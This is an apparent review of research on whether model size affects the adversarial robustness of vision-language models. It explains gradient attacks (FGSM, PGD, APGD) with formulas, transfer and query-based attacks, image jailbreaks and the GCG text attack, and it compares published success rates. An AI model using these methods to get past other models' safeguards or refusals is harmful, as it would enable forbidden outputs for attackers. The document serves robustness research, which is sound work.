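# Model Scale and Adversarial Robustness in Vision-Language Models

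## The models, the attacks and the meanings of scale

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI system that takes images and text as input and answers in text. People use VLMs to caption photographs, answer questions about diagrams and read text in pictures. An adversarial attack on a VLM is an input deliberately altered to make the model give a wrong or forbidden answer. In the most studied kind, the attacker changes the image's pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Adversarial robustness is a model's resistance to such attacks.

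Developers usually release a VLM in several sizes, measured by the number of parameters, the numerical weights adjusted in training. Open families now range from about one billion to more than 200 billion parameters, and the larger versions generally score higher on ordinary tests. Researchers disagree about whether they are also harder to attack. *Chain of Attack* (Xie, Bie and colleagues, 2024) found models with more parameters less susceptible. *Towards Adversarially Robust Vision-Language Models* (Bhagwatkar, Nayak and colleagues, 2024) found that size did not help. *Black-box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) found larger models easier to attack.

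These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the teams used different attacks and counted success differently. Xie's team built its images using other models and then tried them on the victim, the model under attack. Bhagwatkar's team used the victim's own weights, and Zhang's team used only the victim's text replies. Comparing the results requires some terms, starting with the parts of a VLM.

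### How an image reaches the language model

Most VLMs have three parts. A vision encoder turns the image into a series of vectors (lists of numbers), a small connector converts those vectors into the format that a language model uses for words, and the language model processes them together with the user's prompt and writes the answer. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA-1.5, one of the simplest examples of this design. Its encoder is CLIP ViT-L, which OpenAI had already trained to match images with captions. Its connector has two layers, and its language model is Vicuna, with either 7 or 13 billion parameters (7B or 13B).

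Newer designs extend this scheme. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), the connector in Alibaba's Qwen3-VL merges each 2 × 2 block of visual vectors into one, and the model also passes vectors from several encoder layers directly into several layers of the language model.

LLaVA's developers trained the connector and the language model but kept the CLIP image encoder frozen. The 13B version uses a larger Vicuna with the same encoder, so the 7B and 13B models receive identical encoder output for any given image, attacked or not. Different model families also share encoders. *A Survey of Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) lists 13 open VLMs as common attack targets, of which five use EVA ViT-g and four use CLIP ViT-L.

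This matters because most of the weakness may lie in the encoder. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, concluded that adversarial vulnerability passes mainly through it. They found that randomly transforming the image before encoding undid much of the damage, but this is better evidence that the perturbation is fragile than that the encoder is weak. Their training experiments are stronger evidence. Adversarial training, which means training on attacked inputs, made a VLM with an ordinary CLIP encoder worse on both clean and attacked images, but it helped when the encoder was already robust. If that holds generally, adding parameters to the language model does not fix the weakness in the encoder.

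Some recent models have no separate image encoder. *Virtual Encoders in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) finds that the early-to-middle layers of one such model, Google's Gemma 4 12B, act as an encoder, based on evidence that the output depends strongly on the image's own vectors up to layer 22, near the network's midpoint. It is therefore unclear what it would mean to enlarge the language model in such a model while keeping the encoder the same.

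### The perturbation budget and the gradient attacks

Digital images usually store each colour value as one of 256 levels. Researchers rescale these values to run from 0 to 1, so one level is 1/255. The perturbation budget, ε, is the most an attacker may change any single value. At ε = 8/255, each value may move up or down by at most eight levels. This limit is written ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, where δ is the whole perturbation. It applies to each value separately, so the attacker may change all 338,688 values in a 336 × 336 pixel image with three colour channels.

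An attacker who holds the model's weights θ needs a number that measures how far the model is from the correct answer. The training loss serves. For an image x, a prompt p and a correct answer y consisting of the word pieces y₁ … y_T, it is

L(θ; x, p, y) = − Σₜ log P(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, x, p)

The loss is low when the model assigns the correct answer a high probability. Its gradient with respect to the image, ∇ₓL, gives the direction in which a small change to each colour value would raise the loss.

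The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, uses that gradient once. It moves every value by the whole budget in the harmful direction:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ; x, p, y))

To push the model towards a chosen wrong answer t, the attacker replaces y with t and flips the sign, so that the step lowers the loss on t. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) gives both versions.

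FGSM finds the worst case exactly when the model is linear, as Goodfellow and colleagues showed for logistic regression. Deep networks curve, and a gradient measured at the original image may point the wrong way a few levels further on. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore measures it again after each of many small steps. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, adapted here to a VLM, step k is

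xᵏ⁺¹ = Π( xᵏ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ; xᵏ, p, y)) )

Here α is the step size, and Π pulls any value that has left the budget back to its edge.

A toy case shows the difference. Suppose only one colour value matters, measure its change δ in levels, and allow a budget of 8. Let the attacker's loss be the wrong answer's score minus the right answer's, so that the model fails as soon as the loss rises above zero, and let

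loss(δ) = 0.5 − 0.1 · (δ − 3)²

On the clean image the loss is −0.4 and the model answers correctly. The slope there is positive, so FGSM raises the value by all 8 levels. This overshoots the peak at 3 and ends at a loss of −2.0, where the model's answer is correct by a wider margin than before the attack. PGD with one-level steps makes the model answer incorrectly at its first step and reaches the peak at its third.

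| Attack | Values of δ visited | Best loss reached | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −0.4 | right |
| FGSM | 8 | −2.0 | right |
| PGD, steps of 1 | 1, 2, 3 | +0.5 | wrong |
| PGD, steps of 2 | 2, 4, 2, 4 … | +0.4 | wrong |

A tester who ran only FGSM would have called this model robust. A single step of 3 would also have worked, but a real image has hundreds of thousands of values whose best changes depend on one another, and no one step length suits them all.

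In the table's last row, a fixed step of 2 jumps back and forth across the peak without landing on it. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) addresses this with Auto-PGD (APGD), which adjusts the step size as it runs. APGD starts with steps of twice the budget and checks its progress at set points, which in a 100-step run fall after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has stalled without a change in step size, it halves the step and restarts from the best image so far. In the toy case, if the step were halved from 2 to 1 at δ = 2, the next step would reach δ = 3.

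Croce and Hein compared APGD with six set-ups of PGD on 43 image classifiers that other researchers had trained to resist attack. With the usual loss, APGD beat the best of the six on 32 classifiers. They also warn against judging an attack by its number of iterations, because with a fixed step size the loss levels off after a few iterations. Attacks reported as "100 steps of PGD" in two studies may therefore differ considerably in strength.

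### What "larger" refers to

When a study reports an effect of scale, at least four quantities could have grown. Usually it is the language model, which holds most of a VLM's parameters. Google's model card *Gemma 4 31B* puts that model's vision encoder at about 550 million parameters, under 2% of the total. Parameter counts can mislead for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each piece of text. The same card describes a 26B model that activates 4B parameters at a time.

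Encoder size is separate from language model size. *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models* (2025) reports that larger CLIP-type networks are more vulnerable to an attack that places misleading text in the image, which larger encoders are better at reading. This result does not directly show whether a 13B language model is safer than a 7B one.

Scale can also mean the amount of training data. Malik and colleagues found that encoders adversarially pretrained on web-scale image–text data kept far more of their robustness in a new setting than encoders adversarially trained only on ImageNet, a much smaller set of labelled photographs. The web-scale encoders were also mostly bigger networks, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the data. The last meaning of scale is the number of surrogate models, which are models the attacker can fully access and uses to build the attack.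 A study can vary this number without changing the victim model.

Even within one family, the first two quantities often change together. Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Scale*, checked the encoders of four recent families against their released configuration files. The table also includes LLaVA-1.5.

| Family | Language-model sizes | Vision encoder |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 7B, 13B | the same CLIP ViT-L for both |
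| Gemma 3 | 4B, 12B, 27B | one frozen 0.4B encoder for all |
| Molmo 2 | 4B, 8B | the same 0.4B configuration for both |
| Qwen3-VL | 2B to 235B | 0.3B up to the 4B model, 0.4B from the 8B model on |
| InternVL3.5 | 1B to 241B | 0.3B up to the 30B model, 5.5B for 38B and 241B |

InternVL3.5's encoder is nearly twenty times as large at 38B as at 14B, so comparing the two models changes the size of the encoder as well as the language model. Qwen3-VL's encoder varies far less in size, but its developers trained it jointly with each language model, so the encoder weights may differ even between model sizes that use the same type of encoder.

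### Access, refinement and goals

Attacks differ in what the attacker can see. A white-box attack uses the victim's weights and gradients, as FGSM and PGD do in their basic form. A black-box attack works without the weights, in one of two main ways. In a transfer attack, the attacker runs a gradient attack on surrogate models and then gives the finished image to the victim. In a query-based attack, the attacker sends the victim successive versions of an image and uses its replies to decide which changes to keep. Zhang and colleagues use the most restricted form of query-based attack, in which the attacker sees only text replies, with no probabilities, and has no surrogates.

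Papers use these labels differently. Xie and colleagues prefer to call some query-based attacks grey-box, since the attacker learns something from the victim model. Malik and colleagues use "black-box" for an attacker who has the model's weights and gradients but does not know which random transformations the user applies to the image. By the usual definition, that is a white-box attack on a model with an unknown defence. Most of the literature assumes black-box access. Of the 65 studies tabulated in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026), 36 assume black-box access, 16 white-box and 4 grey-box, and 9 mix several.

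How much the attacker refines the attack is a separate question from access. An iterative attack improves repeatedly on the case at hand, by gradients or by the victim's replies. A single-pass attack does not, but the phrase covers three unlike procedures:

- one gradient step on the image, as in FGSM;
- one run of a generator, a network that somebody has trained beforehand to produce perturbations for new images;
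- one prompt, which a tester sends once to see whether the model complies.

The generator needs little compute per image only because it has already been trained. The single prompt may involve no optimization, so its failure is weak evidence of what a gradient step would do. In a transfer attack, the victim may receive one image, once, after the attacker has taken hundreds of gradient steps on surrogates. This attack is still iterative because the attacker refined the image for that particular case.

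Attacks also differ in their goals. An untargeted attack seeks any wrong output and raises the loss on the correct answer. A targeted attack seeks one chosen output and lowers the loss on it. In an example from *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026), the photograph shows a dog in a meadow and the attacker wants a caption about a bedside lamp. A targeted attack is normally much harder because nearly all wrong answers count as failures. An image jailbreak instead aims to make the model comply with a harmful request it would otherwise refuse.

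### Reading a success rate

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal, which each study defines for itself. Zhang and colleagues ask the model whether the image contains the object it actually shows, and count an untargeted attack as successful if the model answers no. A targeted attack succeeds if the model says that the image contains the chosen wrong object and not the real one. Xie and colleagues use a language model to compare the attacked model's caption with the original and target captions. It gives a score of 1 if the caption matches the target, 0.5 if it matches neither, and 0 if the attack fails. An attack that always produces a caption matching neither would therefore have an ASR of 50% without ever reaching its target, so the same ASR can describe different outcomes in the two papers.

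Bhagwatkar and colleagues report scores after the attack instead of ASR. They use accuracy for question answering and CIDEr, a measure of agreement with human captions, for captioning. These scores depend heavily on each model's clean score, which is usually higher for the larger model. On VQAv2, a standard set of questions about photographs, their LLaVA-7B scored 70.0 on clean images and the 13B model 75.4. After an FGSM attack at ε = 8/255, they scored 57.2 and 62.5. Both models lost about 13 points, and the 13B model's lead was 5.4 points before the attack and 5.3 after it, so its higher score under attack does not show that it is more robust.

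Testers also can't assume that a larger model has higher clean accuracy and subtract a typical value for that advantage. Saxena and colleagues compared model sizes within families on clean benchmark questions and found many categories where the smaller model did better. Qwen3-VL 4B beat the 32B version by 22 percentage points on a test of fitting a missing piece into a picture. Testers therefore need to measure clean accuracy on the same images and prompts they use to measure accuracy under attack.

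Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem by using only images that every model in the study answers correctly without an attack, so all the models start at 100% accuracy. But images that the smallest model gets right are probably easy, and a large model may have a larger margin on them before an attack changes its answer.

A fair test of scale also needs models from one family, because robustness can differ greatly between families even at similar sizes. In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, the same targeted attack succeeded more than 45% of the time on Granite-Vision-3.2-2B at larger budgets and about 2% of the time on the similarly small Phi-3.5-Vision. Differences like this could explain any trend across a mixed collection of models. Models within the family should have identical encoders, as in LLaVA-1.5 or Gemma 3, or the tester should at least know how the encoder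 changes.

The attack must be equally strong against every model size, with the same budget, goal and success measure, and the same number of queries if it uses them. Equal step counts are not enough, for the reason Croce and Hein give. A tester also needs some sign that the attack has stopped improving on both the large model and the small one. Otherwise, a model can look robust only because the attack ran out of steps.

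Finally, a test needs enough images. Zhang's team used 57, so one image moves the result by almost two points, and a measured rate of 50% has a 95% margin of about 13 points either way. With the 1,000 examples per task that Bhagwatkar's team used, the margin is about 3 points. To detect a true ten-point difference between two models four times out of five, a tester needs roughly 400 images per model if the rates are near 50%, or somewhat fewer if the tester uses the same images for both models and pairs the results in the analysis.

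## Theory and evidence from image classifiers and text models

Before VLMs existed, researchers studied whether larger models resist adversarial attacks better, mostly using image classifiers, which give each picture one label. A classifier's answer is clearly right or wrong, and a laboratory can train dozens of classifiers at different sizes, so researchers can control for factors that they usually can't in VLM studies. More recently, researchers have studied the same question in text-only language models.

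### A minimum size for smooth models

The main theoretical argument that larger models can be more robust concerns smoothness. A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio of change in output to change in input over all pairs of inputs. If a model's Lipschitz constant is small, a small change to an image cannot change the model's output much. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that a model with too few parameters cannot both fit noisy data closely and be smooth.

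Their setting has n independent training examples with d-dimensional inputs and labels between −1 and 1. The labels contain noise of variance σ², which no function of the input can predict. Suppose a model with p parameters has a mean squared error on these examples of at most σ² − g, so that it has memorized some of the noise. Then, with high probability and up to constant and logarithmic factors,

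Lip(f) ≳ (g/σ) · √(nd/p)

The theorem also assumes that no parameter is enormous and that the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, meaning that any smooth function of a random input stays close to its average. High-dimensional Gaussian data have this property. Fitting n examples generally takes about n parameters, but fitting them with a Lipschitz constant near 1 takes about nd.

The proof uses a counting argument. Suppose n examples have random labels of +1 or −1, and consider one fixed function with Lipschitz constant L. Isoperimetry keeps the function close to its average on most inputs, so it is unlikely to fit both the +1 and the −1 examples, and the chance that it fits all n is at most about exp(−nd/L²). For a class of N functions, the chance that any of them fits is at most N times that. With p parameters, log N is roughly p, so a fit is very unlikely unless L² is at least about nd/p.

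A numerical example with 60,000 data points of 50 dimensions each has nd = 3 million. It omits the constants and noise terms. Inputs have a length of about 1, and the sign of the output decides the label. If the output is 1, the input must move by at least 1/L before the output can reach 0.

| Parameters | Lower bound on L | Largest safe distance that smoothness could guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 7.1 | 0.14 |
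| 750,000 | 2.0 | 0.50 |
| 3,000,000 | 1.0 | 1.00 |

Quadrupling the parameters halves the bound. The figures show only the shape of the trade-off, because the bound mathematicians can prove is far weaker. In *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, Peter (2026) wrote out the constants without trying to optimize them, and the leading one is 1/512.

Bubeck and Sellke compared the rule with real data in what they call a highly speculative discussion. MNIST, a set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels per image, but the images vary in far fewer independent ways. If this effective dimension is between 15 and 150, the rule requires one to ten million parameters. In experiments by Mądry and colleagues, accuracy under attack jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at around three million. For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke assumed an effective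 dimension a couple of orders of magnitude below the pixel count and arrived at 10 to 100 billion parameters, while the robust networks of the time had 0.1 to 1 billion. But they also cite an estimate of about 40 for ImageNet's effective dimension, which would lower the requirement to about 560 million parameters, a size those networks had already reached. Because the result depends so heavily on this uncertain estimate, the rule can't determine how large a VLM should be.

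The theorem also rules out small smooth models without guaranteeing that large models are smooth. A smooth fit with n(d + 1) parameters exists, since one can store every example and place a small bump at each, but ordinary training might not find it. Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli (2023), in *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness*, showed that the outcome depends on the kind of model. They studied two simplified networks trained by least squares. In a random-features model, which has a fixed random first layer, sensitivity to small input changes grows with the number of training examples, however many parameters the model has. In a linearized two-layer network with a symmetric activation function, sensitivity falls as √(nd/p), so that model becomes robust once p is well above nd.

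The theorem differs from the setting of VLM attacks in two further ways. It uses Euclidean distance, whereas most image attacks limit the change to each colour value separately. Bubeck and Sellke expect a similar result to hold under that limit but did not prove it. The original theorem also covers only models that output a single number and are fitted to independent examples. Peter has since proved versions for outputs with many components and for examples that form a Markov chain, in which each depends on the one before.

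### Image classifiers under gradient attacks

Mądry and colleagues tested the effect of capacity directly in 2017 on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They compared a standard network with one that had layers ten times wider and roughly a hundred times the parameters. They trained each network separately on clean images, images attacked with FGSM and images attacked with PGD. This table gives the accuracy in percent on the 10,000 test images, with an attack budget of 8/255.

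| Training images | Network | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | standard | 92.7 | 27.5 | 0.8 |
| Clean | wide | 95.2 | 32.7 | 3.5 |
| FGSM | standard | 87.4 | 90.9 | 0.0 |
| FGSM | wide | 90.3 | 95.1 | 0.0 |
| PGD | standard | 79.4 | 51.7 | 43.7 |
| PGD | wide | 87.3 | 56.1 | 45.8 |

Among networks trained on clean images, the wide one was about five points more accurate against the one-step attack, FGSM. Mądry's team wrote that "Capacity alone helps", but limited the claim to one-step attacks. Against 20 steps of PGD, both networks failed on nearly every image. Networks trained on FGSM images had high accuracy against FGSM but zero accuracy against PGD at either width.

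Only PGD training gave real resistance to PGD, and there the benefit of width depends on the measure. Widening the network raised clean accuracy by 7.9 points but accuracy under the 20-step attack by only 2.1, so the attack lowered the wide network's accuracy by 41.5 points, compared with 35.7 for the standard network. Size also affected whether PGD training worked at all. On MNIST, the smallest networks trained this way assigned every image to the same class, although they could learn the task from clean images.

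*Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) later disputed even the modest benefit for networks without adversarial training. It reports that widening a small convolutional network brought no real robustness against the CW attack, a stronger method based on optimization.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how far adversarial training improves with scale. They trained eight sizes of classifier, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million synthetic CIFAR10 images, and attacked each image with ten PGD steps during training. They then fitted the loss, which mixes performance on clean and attacked images, with

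loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and E is a floor that neither can lower. In the full version, B and E also depend on the quality of the synthetic images.

According to the fit, the model and the dataset should grow at about the same rate when the synthetic images are good. A larger model can therefore be less robust than a smaller one trained on more data with the same compute. Bartoldson's team trained a 79-million-parameter network with the same compute as the previous best network of this design, which had 267 million parameters. The smaller network saw more images and scored about one point higher, at 71.59%, on AutoAttack, the four-attack test that Croce and Hein built around APGD. The team's best model, trained on 500 million images with more compute, reached 73.71%.

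The fit predicts that accuracy under attack will level off near 90%, however much compute and data developers add. Matching human accuracy would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end GPUs by the team's estimate. The ceiling probably reflects flaws in the test more than limits of the networks. Three team members and GPT-4 examined the 2,629 attacked images that the best model got wrong, and the team used their answers to classify 727 as invalid because the attack had erased the object or turned it into something else. An average person would score about 90% on the whole set if credited with every image the model got right. This estimate relies on only three human judges from the same laboratory, but it closely matches the predicted ceiling. CIFAR10 images are only 32 × 32 pixels, so this ceiling may not apply to the larger images that VLMs take.

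### Corruption and worst-case attack

A more recent result seems to give size a much larger role. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 vision models with 20 million to 2.9 billion parameters on ImageNet pictures. They fitted the average attack success rate as

ASR = −13.39 · log₁₀(parameters) + 141.18

where ASR is in percent. Ten times the parameters therefore goes with a success rate about 13 points lower. Training data appeared to matter much less. The larger models had usually seen more data, and when the team separated the two effects, ten times the parameters was worth 12.5 points and ten times the data only 0.5.

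The average covers six kinds of "attack":

- random changes to hue, saturation, contrast and brightness;
- semi-transparent geometric masks over the picture, in an earlier and a more flexible version, which count as two kinds;
- objects cut out of their pictures and placed on black or noisy backgrounds;
- ImageNet-C, which adds noise, blur, weather effects and similar damage;
- ImageNet-R, which consists of paintings, sketches and other renditions of the same objects.

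None of these uses gradients or searches for the change that would hurt a particular model on a particular image. The tester chooses the alteration in advance and applies it to every model. Zimmerli's team calls this a black-box setting and leaves gradient attacks to future work. The fit therefore measures how often models misread damaged or unusual images, a property usually called corruption robustness.

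Corruption robustness is an average over changes chosen without reference to the model, whereas adversarial robustness depends on the worst change within the budget. Consider a linear model whose weights all have the same magnitude, applied to an image with 338,688 colour values. An attacker who moves every value by ε in the harmful direction shifts the model's score by 338,688 · ε times that magnitude. Random moves of the same size mostly cancel, so the typical shift is only about 582 · ε times the magnitude, where 582 is roughly the square root of 338,688. Such a model could withstand random noise hundreds of times larger than the perturbation that defeats it.

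Real networks show the same gap. DINOv2, a family of image encoders, has the lowest success rates in Zimmerli's comparison, at 10.3% for its largest version. In *Dithering Defense*, Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2026) attacked the smallest DINOv2 with 50 steps of PGD at a budget of only 3/255, and its accuracy on a standard classification set fell from 94.89% to zero.

The fit is also an unreliable measure of how size affects corruption robustness because it combines model families that differ in training method and data. Four CLIP models with the same architecture and 428 million parameters each had success rates from 18.5% to 27.1% depending on their training images, a gap that corresponds to a more than fourfold difference in size under the formula. The DINOv2 models allow a cleaner comparison because they were all trained on the same 142 million images, and the larger ones did better.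 At 35 billion parameters, the formula gives a success rate of zero, so it can't hold for today's larger VLMs.

Language models show a similar pattern when their input is altered without targeting a weakness, and scale seems to help most with surface damage such as misspellings. *FLUKE* (2025) compares Llama 3.1 models on altered maths word problems. Its measure of unrobustness for spelling changes fell from 10% for the 8B model to 2% for the 70B and 405B models, but for added negations it was 22%, 17% and 18%. In *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026), splitting words into unusual pieces lowered a 4B model's score on multilingual maths by 21% and a 14B model's by 16%, although the models scored about the same on normal input.

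### Text models under attack

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) ran the closest thing to a controlled test of size in language models. They built text classifiers from two open model families, Pythia (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 14 billion). Their main attack, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), appends ten tokens to the input and uses the model's gradients to choose and improve them over many rounds. They counted only inputs that a model had classified correctly before the attack.

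Without adversarial training, larger models were more robust on only some tasks. On film reviews, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam detection, the 6.7B model was easier to attack than one with 124 million parameters, and on a word-length comparison task, size made no visible difference. Results for Qwen2.5 models, tested on fewer tasks, were equally mixed. The only consistent trend was that larger Qwen2.5 chat models resisted harmful requests better. Those models had already gone through safety training, which Howe and colleagues think explains the difference.

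Adversarial training improved robustness at every model size. In each round, researchers attacked the current model, added 200 successful or attempted attacks to a pool, and trained the model on a mixture of attacked and clean text. On several tasks, the attack success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% after five rounds. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of robustness but more total compute, because each round uses more. Large models that began with an advantage kept it, but the gap did not grow.

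Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, reanalysed the Pythia data under a preregistered plan and estimated that the compute needed to push attack success below 10% grew as model size to the power 0.60 (95% interval 0.42 to 0.78). At that rate, a model ten times larger would need about four times the defensive compute. Pythia's pretraining compute grows roughly in proportion to model size, so defence takes a smaller share of total compute as models grow. The estimate covers one model family, one kind of attack and a training recipe that varied with model size.

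The attacker can also use more compute, and in Howe's experiments the attacker had the advantage at any fixed model size. When the defender doubled the compute used for adversarial training, the attacker could restore the same success rate by less than doubling its own. This advantage narrowed as models grew, and Howe and colleagues suggest that sufficiently large adversarially trained models might eventually take more compute to attack than to defend. That suggestion extrapolates beyond the sizes they tested and assumes that the defender trained against the right attack. When the team moved the adversarial text from the end of the prompt to a point 90% of the way through, large models kept most of their resistance and small ones kept less. When they moved it to the very beginning, no size of model resisted reliably.

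The text results may not carry over to images. GCG searches over discrete substitutions for ten word pieces, whereas an image attacker can follow the gradient directly and adjust hundreds of thousands of values by tiny amounts. A language model that takes a lot of compute to attack through its text may still take little to attack through its vision encoder.

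## Attacks with full access to the model

A white-box attacker builds each image for the exact model under test, so a difference in robustness between a small model and a large one can't come from how well attacks transfer between models. White-box attacks therefore give the cleanest test of scale, but few researchers have used them to compare model sizes while holding everything else fixed.

### LLaVA with 7B and 13B language models

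In July 2024, Bhagwatkar and colleagues ran an early test of this kind on 7B and 13B LLaVA models with the same CLIP ViT-L encoder, which takes 336 × 336 pixel images. They used two captioning datasets, COCO and Flickr30k, and four question-answering datasets: VQAv2 (everyday scenes), OK-VQA (questions that need outside knowledge), TextVQA (text in images) and VizWiz (photographs taken by blind people). They ran untargeted attacks on 1,000 examples per task, using one FGSM step, 100 PGD steps or 100 APGD steps.

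On COCO, at a budget of 8/255, the 7B model scored 119.0 on clean images, 95.6 under single-step FGSM and 12.5 under APGD. The 13B model scored 123.7, 106.4 and 7.0. The 13B model kept a larger share of its clean score than the 7B model under FGSM (86% versus 80%) but a smaller share under APGD (6% versus 11%). On VQAv2, the 13B model kept the larger share under APGD. The table shows the percentage of its clean score that each model kept, with the 7B model first.

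| Task | FGSM, 7B / 13B | PGD, 7B / 13B | APGD, 7B / 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO captions | 80 / 86 | 19 / 12 | 11 / 6 |
| Flickr30k captions | 82 / 84 | 18 / 12 | 9 / 6 |
| OK-VQA | 81 / 81 | 35 / 25 | 26 / 37 |
| TextVQA | 65 / 66 | 28 / 23 | 22 / 26 |
| VizWiz | 88 / 89 | 57 / 57 | 23 / 18 |
| VQAv2 | 82 / 83 | 39 / 46 | 38 / 45 |

Against FGSM, the 13B model did slightly better on most tasks, but outside COCO its lead was under two percentage points. Against APGD, each model did better on three tasks.

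Some of the 13B model's leads over the 7B model look doubtful. APGD should do at least as much damage as PGD, but on OK-VQA the 13B model scored 23.1 under APGD and 15.7 under PGD. If we take each model's lower score under the two attacks, the 13B model falls slightly behind on OK-VQA and leads by less than a point on TextVQA. The 7B model still leads on both captioning datasets and on VizWiz, so VQAv2 is the only task where the 13B model clearly scores higher under attack.

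Even there, the two models lost nearly the same number of points, 43.3 for the 7B model and 41.8 for the 13B. A stronger attack may also have lowered the remaining accuracy further. Malik and colleagues attacked a 7B LLaVA with a CLIP encoder of the same type, on 500 images per task. A single APGD run left it with 26.3% on VQAv2, almost the same as the 26.7% that Bhagwatkar's team measured. They then ran a stronger version that targets several of the human reference answers in turn and attacks the surviving images again at higher numerical precision, and accuracy fell to zero. A question often has more than one acceptable answer, so if an attack suppresses only one, the model can still give another. Malik's team did not attack a 13B model, but if its accuracy also fell to zero, the gap between 38% and 45% would disappear.

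### Copied figures at the other budgets

In an appendix, Bhagwatkar and colleagues also give results for 4/255 and 16/255 and conclude that size helps only against FGSM. Most of the 13B figures behind that conclusion are wrong. At 4/255, the 13B model's FGSM scores equal its clean scores to two decimals on all six tasks, as if the attack had no effect. Its PGD scores equal the 7B model's on all six tasks, and its APGD scores do on five. At 16/255, all twelve of its PGD and APGD scores are the same as the 7B model's, except that PGD and APGD are swapped on two tasks.

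The team published the study that November, retitled *Improving Adversarial Robustness in Vision-Language Models with Architecture and Prompt Design* (Bhagwatkar, Nayak and colleagues, 2024). Both tables are unchanged, so the study's evidence on how model size affects robustness to iterative attacks comes from one perturbation budget, 8/255.

The FGSM scores at 16/255 look genuine, and they weaken the case that size helps against one-step attacks. On COCO the 7B model kept 86% of its clean score and the 13B model 81%, whereas at 8/255 the 13B model kept more. Across all the tasks at 16/255, each model kept the larger share on three. FGSM also damaged the 7B model's captions less at 16/255 (a score of 102.0) than at 8/255 (95.6), as happens when a single long step overshoots. Mądry and colleagues had found that greater capacity modestly helped classifiers against one-step attacks, but in these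 two VLMs the benefit is too small and unstable to count on.

### Newer and larger models

The step from 7B to 13B is small compared with the range of sizes in current model families. In *Mind the Spike*, Ngnawé, Pequignot and colleagues (2026) ran a white-box attack on models of up to 38 billion parameters, including Qwen3-VL at 4B, 8B and 32B. The attack targeted the model's internal state rather than its answer. In some VLMs, a few fixed channels of the language model's internal state take values thousands of times larger than usual, called spikes, at one or more image positions. The team found spikes in 10 of 25 models, then used gradients to change the image so as to create or remove them.

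At a budget of only 1/255, the attack created a spike on 53% to 100% of eligible images in the eight models where the team could test this. On 40 images per model, the success rates for Qwen3-VL were 95% at 4B, 82.5% at 8B and 92.5% at 32B. The lowest and highest rates differ by five images, so these data show no trend with size. For InternVL3.5, the rates were 80% at 4B, 100% at 8B and 14B, and 52.5% at 38B. The large drop at 38B may be unrelated to the language model's size, because InternVL3.5 also changes to a much bigger vision encoder at that size.

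The attack rarely changed the models' answers to yes-or-no questions about which objects a picture contains, which stayed the same after 93% to 100% of attempts, and VQAv2 accuracy changed by 0.6 to 4.9 points. This is weak evidence that the answers are robust, because the attack was not optimized to change them and stopped as soon as the spike appeared or vanished. Ordinary corruptions such as noise and brightness changes altered the yes-or-no answer on 3.5% to 26.5% of trials, often more than the attack did. The experiment shows that an attacker can create or remove the spike in a 32B model about as easily as in a 4B model, using the smallest change an ordinary image file can record.

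Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, used PGD on 500 VQAv2 questions to directly attack the answers of two models with different designs. One was LLaVA-1.5-13B, and the other was Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision, which they describe as an 8B language model with a larger encoder (ViT-H) and a connector that feeds image information into the language model at many layers. They concluded that Llama lost less accuracy than LLaVA, particularly at large perturbation budgets.

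| Budget | LLaVA-1.5-13B accuracy, % | Llama 3.2 Vision accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 87.4 | 42.8 |
| 2/255 | 80.4 | 36.2 |
| 8/255 | 79.0 | 33.0 |
| 16/255 | 76.8 | 36.2 |
| 128/255 | 67.4 | 37.4 |

Llama's clean score is far below the 75.2% that Meta reports, and Fox and colleagues think their prompts or settings probably caused this. A model that already gets most questions wrong can lose fewer points. At 8/255, LLaVA kept 90% of its clean accuracy and Llama kept 77%, so the ranking reverses when measured by the share of clean accuracy kept.

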